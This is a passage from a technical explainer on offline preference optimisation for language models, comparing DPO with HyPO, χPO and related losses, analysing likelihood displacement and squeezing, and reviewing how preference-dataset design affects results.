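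They then trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a public dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Their starting model, fine-tuned on a different dataset, Alpaca, gave safe responses 41.6% of the time. DPO raised this to 55.4% and PPO to 99.5%. When they fine-tuned the starting model on SafeRLHF's safe responses first, DPO reached 71.8%. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to a smaller mismatch between the model and the preference pairs. The smaller mismatch may explain part of the gain, but the extra fine-tuning also teaches the model to give safe responses, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of coverage.

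Changing the preference pairs mattered about as much. Removing pairs with two unsafe responses raised the safety rate to 80.8%, and also removing pairs with two safe responses raised it to 95.8%. The second removal made the model much less helpful, because it left no comparisons between two acceptable answers. Repeated rounds of DPO on the model's own responses, labelled by a reward model, raised the safety rate to 99.9% but left the model far less helpful than PPO did.

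The worst result came from CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems. After DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, a 34-billion-parameter model solved none of the test problems, while the supervised model solved 15.2% and the PPO model 22.4%. Many of the DPO model's outputs were meaningless fragments of code. Poor coverage could explain this, but iterative DPO, in which developers refresh the preference pairs between rounds, also solved only 3.2%. These 2024 experiments used older models, and they do not show how much of DPO's disadvantage came from the data and how much from the loss or its settings.

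### Adding a penalty on fresh samples

The remedy that follows most directly from Song and colleagues' analysis is to force DPO to stay in the KL ball. Ideally, one would discard every policy whose KL divergence exceeds $2R'/\beta$ and then minimise the DPO loss over the rest. Nobody can sort through all policies in this way, so their method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), adds a penalty to the loss:

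$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of stored pairs. It also samples new responses from the current policy and compares their probabilities under the policy and the reference model to estimate the KL divergence. It then updates the policy using both terms. The new responses need no labels. The developer has to choose $\lambda$ by trial and error, because $R'$ is unknown.

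The original DPO loss comes from an objective with a KL penalty, but DPO applies this regularisation only to responses in the stored pairs. HyPO adds a KL penalty on responses sampled from the current policy, which discourages moving probability to unlabelled text. These samples show how far the policy has moved, but not whether the new text is good. In the earlier four-response example, HyPO would discourage the policy that nearly always gives D, but it would discourage an equal move to C, the best response, just as strongly.

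On TL;DR, the dataset of Reddit summaries, HyPO did better than DPO at both model sizes, with GPT-4 as judge and three runs of each method:

| Starting model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO's win rates were still below published figures for PPO. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better than DPO's implicit reward, an advantage their coverage theory would not capture. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. Its average score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, was 8.10 before training, 7.75 after DPO and 8.09 after HyPO, so HyPO avoided nearly all of the drop seen with DPO but did not improve the score.

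The KL figures are also a check on the theory. A divergence of 49 means the trained policy's responses are typically $e^{49}$, or about $10^{21}$, times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. By any ratio-based measure, the data cover such a policy very poorly, yet it won half of its comparisons. Much of the ratio probably reflects wording choices that matter little to the judge, and generalisation from the stored pairs may account for much of the rest.

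### Pessimism about poorly covered responses

A different remedy is to assume the worst about responses that the data cover poorly. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning call this pessimism. In a simple version, the learner subtracts a margin of uncertainty from each estimated reward, so a response with a high estimate based on little evidence ranks below one with a slightly lower but well-supported estimate. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies pessimism to preference data, which then need to cover only one good policy. Song and colleagues point out that its algorithm requires too much computation to run on language models.

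Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, found a cheaper way to build pessimism into DPO. They argue that the KL penalty is too weak because it grows only with the logarithm of the coverage ratio. Their alternative, the chi-squared penalty, grows with the ratio itself. Up to constants, it equals the policy's average coverage ratio:

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

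Suppose a policy gives a particular response half the time. If the reference model gives it one time in a thousand, the response adds 250 to $C^\pi$ and about 3.1 to the KL divergence. If the reference model gives it one time in a million, it adds 250,000 and about 6.6. Huang and colleagues prefer the steeper penalty, the one based on $C^\pi$, because $C^\pi$ tracks how unreliable the reward estimates are. They prove that a reward model's error on a policy's responses is at most about $\sqrt{C^\pi}$ times its error on the reference model's responses.

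Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), keeps the form of the DPO loss and adds one term to the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\varphi(z_w)-\beta\,\varphi(z_l)\big)\right], \qquad z_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}, \qquad \varphi(z)=z+\log z$$

The full version also clips the difference between the two rewards. The added $z$ gives the chi-squared penalty, and the logarithm keeps every probability above zero, which the derivation requires. For rewards between 0 and $R$, the best policy under the new objective multiplies a response's probability by at most about $1+R/\beta$, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ under the KL penalty. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, these limits are about 11 and 22,000.

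One of their examples shows what this does when the data are uninformative. With 100 comparisons, it works as follows. The reference model gives an adequate response, worth 0.5, half the time and a worthless one 49% of the time. It gives each of two rare responses, X and Y, 0.5% of the time. The learner knows that one of these is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which is which. In about 13% of datasets neither appears, and both guesses then fit the labels equally well. If X is the good one and the learner guesses Y, the policies are:

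| Method | Beta | Adequate response | Y (worthless) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| DPO | 0.2 | 83% | 10% | 0.42 |
| χPO | 0.1 | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

A larger beta protects DPO from the wrong guess, but it also keeps more of the reference model's worthless responses. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which DPO fails at every value of beta. They also prove that adding a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO, as several researchers had proposed, does not solve the problem for general policies.

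The main theorem for χPO bounds how far its expected reward can fall below that of any other policy $\pi'$. After $n$ comparisons, the shortfall is at most of order $\sqrt{C^{\pi'}/n}$, where $C^{\pi'}$ is the coverage coefficient of $\pi'$, multiplied by factors that depend on the range of rewards and the number of candidate policies. χPO therefore does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. The reference model has a coefficient of 1, so χPO should not end up much worse than its starting point. The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, responses from the reference model and a well-chosen beta. The ideal beta depends on $C^{\pi'}$, which the developer does not know.

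Pessimism holds down the probability of a rare response even when that response really is good. In the earlier example, the reference model gives one response one time in a thousand, and its reward is 1 higher than that of every alternative. With beta at 0.1 and the rewards known exactly, the KL objective raises the response's probability to 96%, while the χPO objective raises it only to about 0.9%. Beta would have to fall to about 0.002 for χPO's best policy to give the response half the time.

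In tests on TL;DR with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, χPO's main advantage over DPO was that its performance dropped less with longer training or a smaller beta. At a standard setting, with beta at 0.05 and one pass through the data, χPO's win rate was 56.5% and DPO's was 55.8%, a difference within the noise. After four passes, the rates were 48.0% and 38.0%. With beta at 0.005 and one pass, they were 50.6% and 14.7%. A developer who tunes DPO carefully and stops early may therefore gain little from χPO on this task.

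Neither method adjusts the strength of its penalty to how good the reference model is on each prompt. *Explicit Preference Optimization* proves, under fairly mild assumptions, that if the reference model is ideal on some prompts and poor on others, a policy trained with any of a broad family of DPO-like losses can't improve on the poor ones without moving away from the ideal on the rest. χPO belongs to this family, apart from its clipping.

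### Whether covering the best policy is enough

Song and colleagues conjectured that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs data that cover more than the best policy, because the penalty is too weak to act as pessimism. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) supports this conjecture with a single-decision problem in which the data cover the best policy well, but the plug-in method, which estimates the rewards and then optimises as if the estimates were exact, still fails. The proof is for rewards that the learner observes directly, so it does not settle the question for preference labels.

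*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) reports, however, that in one-step problems with a KL penalty, coverage of the best policy is both necessary and sufficient for learning with a suitable algorithm. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) reports that, without pessimism, the known guarantees require either coverage of all policies or a number of samples that grows exponentially as beta shrinks, and that pessimism reduces this growth to polynomial. The exponential factor resembles the $e^{2R'/\beta}$ above and suggests that a plug-in method can still be safe when beta is large.

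Newer work also treats coverage as something a developer can design. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that a well-chosen offline source can give near-optimal coverage for all later rounds of training, which matters when developers use the offline pairs only to start training.

Preference data are harder to learn from than observed rewards, and the guarantees depend on assumptions about the people judging. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can be circular, covering the best policy is not enough for any algorithm. They construct two sets of preferences that are consistent with the same data but require different policies. No number of additional comparisons from the same source can show which of the two is correct.

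## Where probability moves during offline training

DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses. For example, a policy might produce each response in a pair 10% of the time before training, then produce the chosen one 5% of the time and the rejected one 0.1% of the time afterwards. The chosen response is now 50 times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss has fallen, but 14.9 percentage points of probability have moved to other responses. The loss can also fall without this shift, so the explanation has to come from how training changes the model.

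### What one pair does to the policy

The DPO gradient raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's with equal weight. If each response has its own logit, a small step adds some amount $\delta$ to the chosen logit and subtracts $\delta$ from the rejected one. The chosen response's log-probability then changes by about

$$\delta\,\big(1-\pi(y_w\mid x)+\pi(y_l\mid x)\big),$$

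which is always positive. In such a model, a pair can't lower its own chosen response. In a language model it can, because the parameters that produce the rejected response also help to produce the chosen one.

### Suppression and dispersion

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe three tendencies of DPO. The rejected response's probability drops drastically, training degrades into suppressing rejected responses, and probability disperses to responses outside the data. Their argument uses the slope of the loss with respect to each probability:

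$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi(y_l\mid x)} \Big/ \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi(y_w\mid x)} = -\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}$$

If the chosen response has a probability of 10% and the rejected one 0.1%, the loss is 100 times as steep with respect to the rejected response's probability. Yan and colleagues conclude that training then has little control over the chosen response's probability, which tends to fall along with the rejected one's because the two responses share many tokens. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) also attributes this fall to the dominance of the rejected response, which it traces to the shape of the logarithm.

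The ratio is correct but exaggerates the imbalance, because an optimiser adjusts parameters, not probabilities directly. The same small change in a logit moves a probability of 0.1% about 90 times less than it moves one of 10%, which almost cancels the steeper slope. With respect to log-probabilities, the two slopes are always equal and opposite. They also balance with respect to DPO's implicit rewards, as they do for the two rewards in reward-model training, which Yan and colleagues contrast with DPO. One difference is that a reward model's scores, unlike DPO's probabilities, don't have to sum to one, so lowering one score does not force others up.

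In a toy experiment, a small neural network picked from ten responses to each of four prompts. Four responses were labelled chosen, four were labelled rejected, and two never appeared in the data. The chosen responses became more likely at first and less likely later, while the unseen ones gained probability. With only two unseen responses, the experiment can't show whether probability spreads across many responses or concentrates on a few.

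### Pairs whose responses are too similar

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss also drops. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

To rule out complicated causes, each run used a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. After one epoch of SFT, the model was trained with DPO on one pair of tokens. The figures below show the largest drop in probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

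| Model | Preference | Chosen token's probability | Some of the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | yes (other spellings) |

The largest fall in probability was harmless because the notable gains went to other spellings of the same answer. Gemma-2B had a smaller fall, but there the probability moved to the opposite answer.

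In the model's last layer, each token has a vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with a hidden vector that represents the preceding text. A DPO step moves the hidden vector towards the chosen token's vector and away from the rejected token's. This also raises the logit of any other token whose vector points in the direction of the chosen vector minus the rejected one.

Suppose the first number in each token's vector measures how negative the token is, and the second measures how plain it is. Training changes only the hidden vector, moving it by the difference between No and Never, which is (−1, 1).

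| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (1, 1) | 0 | 60% | 28.5% |
| Never (rejected) | (2, 0) | −2 | 20% | 1.3% |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | +2 | 20% | 70.2% |

No and Never are both negative, so the difference between them mostly removes negativity, which favours Yes. No is now 22 times as likely as Never, up from three times, so the policy has learned the preference correctly, but it usually gives the wrong answer.

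For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden vectors at each position of the chosen and rejected responses. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly, and it predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The derivation treats hidden vectors as freely adjustable and replaces a set of changing coefficients with 1, so the prediction needed testing. Razin and colleagues trained three models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. On UltraFeedback, the order of the scores matched the order of the falls exactly. Training on low-scoring pairs made their chosen responses more likely. Edit distance, which counts differences in the text itself, did not predict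 the falls.

Their most worrying experiment used response pairs that the models had generated themselves. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a safety test, Gemma-2B-IT or Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated two responses. A judge model labelled each as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred to non-refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so a separate reward model ranked them.

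DPO on these pairs was meant only to make the models refuse, but it reduced Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on test prompts. Training only on pairs with two refusals caused the drop, and so did training only on pairs with two non-refusals. This may also help explain why Xu and colleagues got safer models when they removed pairs whose responses were both safe or both unsafe.

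### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, predict that the lost probability gathers on whatever the model already considers most likely. They start with an update that only lowers one token, $l$. A step of size $\eta$ changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_l = -\eta\,(1-\pi_l), \qquad \Delta z_k = \eta\,\pi_k \quad \text{for every other token } k$$

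The most likely of the other tokens gets the largest increase. The next table shows one large step, with $\eta=1$, from the same starting distribution.

| Token | Before | After lowering the rare token | After lowering the top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 80% | 88.7% | 74.3% |
| Second | 15% | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Third | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.8% |
| Rare | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.11% |

The rare token's probability falls by only 0.08 percentage points, but the top token's rises by 8.7, nearly all of it from the two tokens in between. Lowering the rare token's probability would almost halve the second token's, even if the second token belonged to a good response.

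DPO combines this downward push with an upward push on the chosen response. Where both responses continue the same preceding text, the upward push exactly cancels the boost that the downward push gives to other tokens, so no squeezing occurs. After the responses diverge, the model predicts their next tokens from different contexts, so nothing directly cancels the downward push on the rejected response's later tokens. Shared parameters can then carry the effect to other text. The proof for a single downward push makes squeezing plausible in DPO, but only experiments can show how strong it is.

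Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset or UltraFeedback. They tracked the probability of the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and unrelated text. None of these became more likely during DPO. At each position in the chosen response, they also recorded the log-probability of the policy's most likely token. Summed over positions, this rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, faster than the log-probability of the chosen responses had risen during SFT. The policy had put much more probability on its top-ranked tokens, which Ren and Sutherland suggest could explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO. However, many developers train for only one epoch.

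The squeezing and dispersion accounts are compatible if the most likely response is missing from the data, as it often is when another model wrote the pairs. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that a bad response that was already likely after SFT can gain probability even while the chosen response does too. Checking that the chosen responses have not become less likely therefore does not rule out this problem.

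### Why off-policy rejected responses make it worse

A rejected response from another source is often already unlikely under the policy, like the rare token in the table. Lowering its probability frees almost none for other responses and mainly strengthens the policy's top choice. A rejected response sampled from the policy is more likely to be one of its top choices, so lowering its probability frees more for alternatives. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) offers this as a reason on-policy DPO often does better.

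Yan and colleagues varied the sources of the chosen and rejected responses separately. For on-policy responses, Baichuan2, the model being trained, wrote eight solutions to each problem in MATH, a dataset of competition questions, and GPT-4 picked the best and worst. Off-policy chosen responses were the dataset's own solutions, and off-policy rejected responses came from Qwen1.5-7B. GPT-4 then scored the trained models, and the table shows how often it gave full marks.

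| Chosen response | Rejected response | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Own | Own | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Dataset | Own | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Own | Qwen | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Dataset | Qwen | 26.8% | 46.6% |

In the 13B model, replacing the rejected response did more damage than replacing the chosen one, as the squeezing account predicts. The 33B model did not show this pattern, and its fully off-policy version came within a point of the best result. Changing the source of the responses also changed their quality and style, so their probability under the policy is only one possible explanation, even for the 13B result. The refusal experiment shows that a model's own responses can also cause severe displacement.

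### When a fall is harmful

Some falls are unavoidable. For responses drawn from the reference model,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) \le 0$$

If the reference model wrote both responses in every pair, any change to the policy must lower their average log-probability, given enough pairs. The average for chosen responses can still rise if the average for rejected ones falls by more. Song and colleagues note that an earlier explanation of why chosen responses become less likely assumed that the reference model's outputs are distributed like the chosen responses alone, in which case the chosen average must fall. They consider this assumption unrealistic because the reference model more naturally supplies both responses in a pair.

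Their own explanation is that the chosen response may only be the better of two mediocre ones, in which case the policy improves by moving probability to a better response outside the data. Their simulations showed that this depends on shared features. Without them, the probability could go to poor responses.

Kim and colleagues identify another case in which a fall in probability is useful. In their analysis, a DPO step raises a response's probability when the response wins more often than the policy's implicit rewards predict, and lowers it when the response wins less often. For example, a response that wins 60% of its comparisons should lose probability if the implicit rewards predict that it wins 80%.

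The task largely determines how much a fall in the preferred response's probability matters. An open-ended request has many good answers, so probability lost by one may well move to another. A maths problem has few correct answers, which is why *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) considers displacement especially damaging there. It cites several studies in which DPO weakened mathematical reasoning. Pushing rejected responses down can also help, and *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests it may partly explain why DPO generalises better than SFT.

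### Adding a supervised term

The most common repair adds an SFT loss on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\,\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

The extra term penalises any fall in the chosen response's probability, regardless of how the gap between the chosen and rejected responses changes. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, it prevented the drop in refusals. But it doesn't control the rejected response's probability. When the best response is missing from the data, it also penalises the fall that Song and colleagues consider useful.

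A model can lose accuracy even when the probability of the chosen responses stays roughly stable. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 pairs about financial filings, using per-token average log-probabilities and an SFT term with a weight of 0.5. The chosen responses' implicit reward stayed roughly flat, and over 96% of the growth in the gap between chosen and rejected rewards came from suppressing rejected responses. In tests with eight random seeds, accuracy fell by 0.55 points at extracting details from filings, by 3.5 at writing tool calls and by 30 at sorting queries into five categories.

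The sorting task requires only a label, but most chosen responses in the training pairs were analyses of about 200 words, and no pair involved sorting. Yuan did not train a version without the SFT term, so the experiment cannot show whether the term limited the damage. Strict matching also understated extraction accuracy partway through training, putting it at 62%, whereas accepting "1" for "Item 1" raised it to 99%.

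### Filtering similar pairs

Razin and colleagues found that keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates dropped again when they kept more. Scoring the pairs takes one pass through the data, and the scores apply only to the model that produced them.

Discarding at least 85% of a dataset is a major drawback, especially for a developer who wants the model to learn fine distinctions. A pair of similar refusals may be the only evidence about which is more helpful. ComPO, the method in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, instead identifies pairs that the model barely separates and treats them differently from the rest.

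### Reweighting and related changes to training

If unlikely rejected responses cause squeezing, a developer can weaken the updates from those responses. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) detects rejected responses to which the policy already assigns low probability and reduces the learning rate for them. In simulations that reproduce Ren and Sutherland's cases, this kept updates stable and preserved more variety in the output distribution. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) makes a similar diagnosis for models that process images and text, attributing the problem to rejected responses that are too easy to tell apart from the chosen ones. DPO already gives such pairs less weight, but often doesn't reduce it enough.

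Yan and colleagues' version, Flex-DPO, uses a separate beta for the rejected response. It beat standard DPO on their maths tests, but on poem writing, with the chosen beta at 0.1, lowering the rejected beta below about 0.08 brought no consistent improvement. They warn that if the rejected beta is too low, training starts to resemble SFT and generalises less well.

Ren and Sutherland included the rejected responses in SFT to make them more likely before DPO. The resulting model won 47% of comparisons with a normally trained one before DPO. After four epochs of DPO on both models, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimiser rather than the data or loss, because it traces squeezing to errors that grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply.

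Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, change the penalty from which DPO derives its loss. They prove that the DPO loss is also consistent with an objective that penalises changes only to responses in the data. If some unseen response has at least as high a reward, the best policies for that objective cut each stored response to 37% of its reference probability or less. Their alternative, SquaredPO, removes this incentive by replacing the implicit reward with

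$$\beta\,\frac{\log t}{t}, \qquad t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Halving the chosen response's probability lowers the implicit reward by twice as much as it does under DPO. The reported tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR showed less displacement and performance competitive with DPO. But the implicit reward peaks when $t$ is about 2.7, so the loss discourages the policy from making any chosen response more than about 2.7 times as likely as it was at the start. That would prevent the policy from learning a good response it almost never gives, such as the mathematician's proof in the earlier example.

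## Narrow and broad preference datasets compared

Instead of changing the loss, a developer can change the dataset, most obviously by adding variety. The effect of variety is hard to measure, because a dataset with more prompts is usually larger too, and one with more generators often contains better responses. Comparing existing datasets does not solve this problem. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares five public datasets by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each, but these datasets differ in prompts, generators and judges at once.

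### More prompts or more responses per prompt

A developer with a fixed labelling budget has to choose between more prompts and more responses per prompt. *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested this choice on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which has two responses per prompt. Two older models, Curie and Alpaca, wrote two more for each prompt, and a reward model ranked the responses. A total of 48,000 ranked responses could cover 24,000 prompts with two responses each, 16,000 with three or 12,000 with four.

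They trained OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, models from 2022 and 2023, either with a loss that uses the whole ranking or with SFT on the top response alone. They did not test DPO. A different reward model scored the results on test prompts from the same dataset:

| Model and training | 24,000 prompts, 2 responses | 16,000 prompts, 3 responses | 12,000 prompts, 4 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, ranking loss | 53.8 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
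| OPT-1.3B, SFT | 52.6 | 54.2 | 55.1 |
| LLaMA-7B, ranking loss | 55.2 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| LLaMA-7B, SFT | 54.6 | 55.5 | 56.1 |

Having more responses per prompt won in every row. With a budget of 6,000 responses, four per prompt also beat two in every case.

The budget is equal only if we count ranked responses. Four responses to a prompt allow six comparisons and two allow one, so the 12,000 prompts with four responses each provide 72,000 comparisons, while the 24,000 prompts with two each provide only 24,000. The best of four responses also tends to be better than the best of two. This probably explains much of the gain, since SFT uses only the top response and still improved by about as much as the ranking loss. Song, Yu and colleagues give a similar explanation for the SFT results.

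They also tried to measure the variety of the prompts themselves. Their measure is

$$d = u\,\sqrt{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts and $u$ is the share of two-token sequences in them that are distinct. Across 24 subsets with 1,500 to 36,000 prompts, scores rose roughly in a straight line with $d$. This is weak evidence for variety, because the square root alone would produce the levelling-off that they saw as datasets grew.

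A better test kept the number of prompts at 12,000 and chose half of them to share little wording with the rest. This raised the distinct share from about 17% to 18%. OPT-1.3B's scores changed by −0.4 to +0.9 points, and the average gain of about 0.25 is too small to separate from noise.

*Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe, seems to support the opposite conclusion. It formed more and more pairs from UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, increasing the dataset from 64,000 pairs to 180,000 and then 383,000 with the same 64,000 prompts. Average performance after DPO hardly changed, and scores dropped slightly on DROP (reading comprehension), GSM8K (school maths) and AlpacaEval (general instructions). Enlarging a dataset with new prompts instead noticeably improved several benchmark scores.

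Differences in what the extra pairs contained help reconcile the two studies. Four responses make six pairs, and the largest version of UltraFeedback includes nearly all of them. Half of these pairs leave out the best response, so training on them favours a second- or third-best response over a worse one. Song, Yu and colleagues' longer rankings could instead supply a new top response. Adding a response that beats the existing ones can help more than adding comparisons among the same few responses, which seem to contribute little.

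The *Tulu 3* experiments show that dataset size alone is not enough, but neither experiment varied the number of prompts while keeping the number of labels fixed.

### Which prompts to add

New prompts help in some cases but not others. *Tulu 3* compared 100,000 prompts already used in SFT with unused prompts from the same sources, and the unused prompts gave slightly better results. But for WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, adding only the prompts already used in SFT worked better than adding both kinds. In the best mix from one set of trials, including the unused WildChat prompts lowered the average score from 62.3 to 61.6.

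Targeted prompts also had uneven effects. Synthetic prompts with precise formatting instructions raised scores on the test of that skill, but synthetic maths and coding prompts did not improve maths or coding, and slightly lowered the average score. Many of these differences are small. In the SFT stage, changing only the random seed moved the 8-billion-parameter model's average by up to 0.3 points and the 70-billion-parameter model's by up to 2.6.

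The final mixes beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the smaller model (about 271,000 pairs) and 3.3 points for the larger one (about 334,000 pairs). These gains cannot be attributed to breadth alone, because the mixes are also much larger, newer models wrote the responses, and some pairs include a response from the model in training. The developers also chose the mixes for their scores on a set of development benchmarks, which tends to exaggerate any advantage measured on those benchmarks. However, the benchmarks cover knowledge, maths, reading, instruction following and safety, so the gains were not confined to one kind of prompt.

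Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, got better results from training on 10% of the UltraFeedback prompts than from training on the whole dataset. They chose the prompts on which a model's predicted preferences varied most from one pair of responses to another. The variance is 0.16 if half the predictions are 90% and the other half 10%, and close to zero if every prediction is close to 50%. They show that prompts with near-zero variance can produce only small DPO updates. A prompt therefore adds little if its candidate responses are all about equally good, however unusual the prompt is.

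### How many candidates to sample

Many developers sample several candidates for each prompt, score them and keep one pair. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes an example in which the developers sampled four responses per prompt from the SFT model and had a judge model score them. They usually paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, and discarded pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

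*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a larger pool of candidate responses gives better preference pairs. It sampled between 5 and 200 responses per UltraFeedback prompt from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A reward model picked the best and worst responses to form one pair per prompt, so the size of the dataset stayed the same as the pool grew.

Performance did not improve steadily with more candidates for any of the four models, and it clearly declined for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. As the pool grows, its best and worst responses become more extreme. If rewards are normally distributed, the best and worst of five responses are on average 1.2 standard deviations from the mean, compared with about 2.7 for the best and worst of 200.

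To find out which end of the reward distribution caused the problem, Xiao and colleagues took 200 candidates per prompt and selected responses at seven points: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. The 21 possible pairings gave 21 datasets, and they trained all four models on each. Models usually performed best when the rejected response was two standard deviations below the mean rather than the minimum. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing that response with one two standard deviations above the mean gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points higher than pairing the maximum and minimum. Pairing two good responses, two and one standard deviations above the mean, gave only 34.6%.

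Their practical method uses the best of all the candidates as the chosen response and the worst of five random candidates as the rejected one. With this rule, performance improved with more candidates, up to a point. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for two standard deviations below the mean, although for normally distributed rewards it is usually closer to one. The rejected response's exact position in the reward distribution may therefore matter less than avoiding the very worst responses.

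Training loss was lowest when the best response was paired with the worst, which Xiao and colleagues suspect is a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 responses may have such obvious faults that the model learns little from rejecting it. It may also be less likely under the policy, in which case the squeezing effect could contribute.

A larger pool does not necessarily make the training data broader, because only two responses per prompt are kept. The main test, AlpacaEval 2, has 805 general instructions, so these results are limited evidence about maths or safety.

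### Pooling responses from many models

*UltraFeedback* (2023) uses a pool of 17 models of differing ability to avoid responses that are too similar to compare. Four of the models answer each prompt, and GPT-4 labels the answers. The paper justifies this design on the grounds that earlier datasets were either hard to scale up or too limited in subject or form.

*Tulu 3* follows the same plan with newer models. It keeps the prompts from UltraFeedback and two other datasets, replaces the responses and labels using its own pipeline, and gets better results after DPO. More capable models wrote the new responses and GPT-4o judged them, so the gain cannot be attributed to a broader pool.

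Other developers keep the prompts varied but use very few generators. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) takes about 265,000 prompts from *Tulu 3* and has two small Qwen models answer each one. The pairs need no judge because the stronger 3-billion-parameter model always writes the chosen response and the 1.5-billion-parameter model always writes the rejected one.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tests whether such a recipe benefits from more generators, using the prompts of the preference mix made for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. Datasets with a single pair of generators raised the average over seven benchmarks by 0.55 points, and a dataset that mixed several pairs raised it by 0.79. Some benchmarks showed larger differences, in opposite directions. The score on HumanEval, a coding test, fell by 0.5 points with single pairs and rose by 1.2 with several,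 while the score on GSM8K was roughly unchanged with single pairs and fell by 1.4 with several.

### When a mixture of authors makes safety training worse

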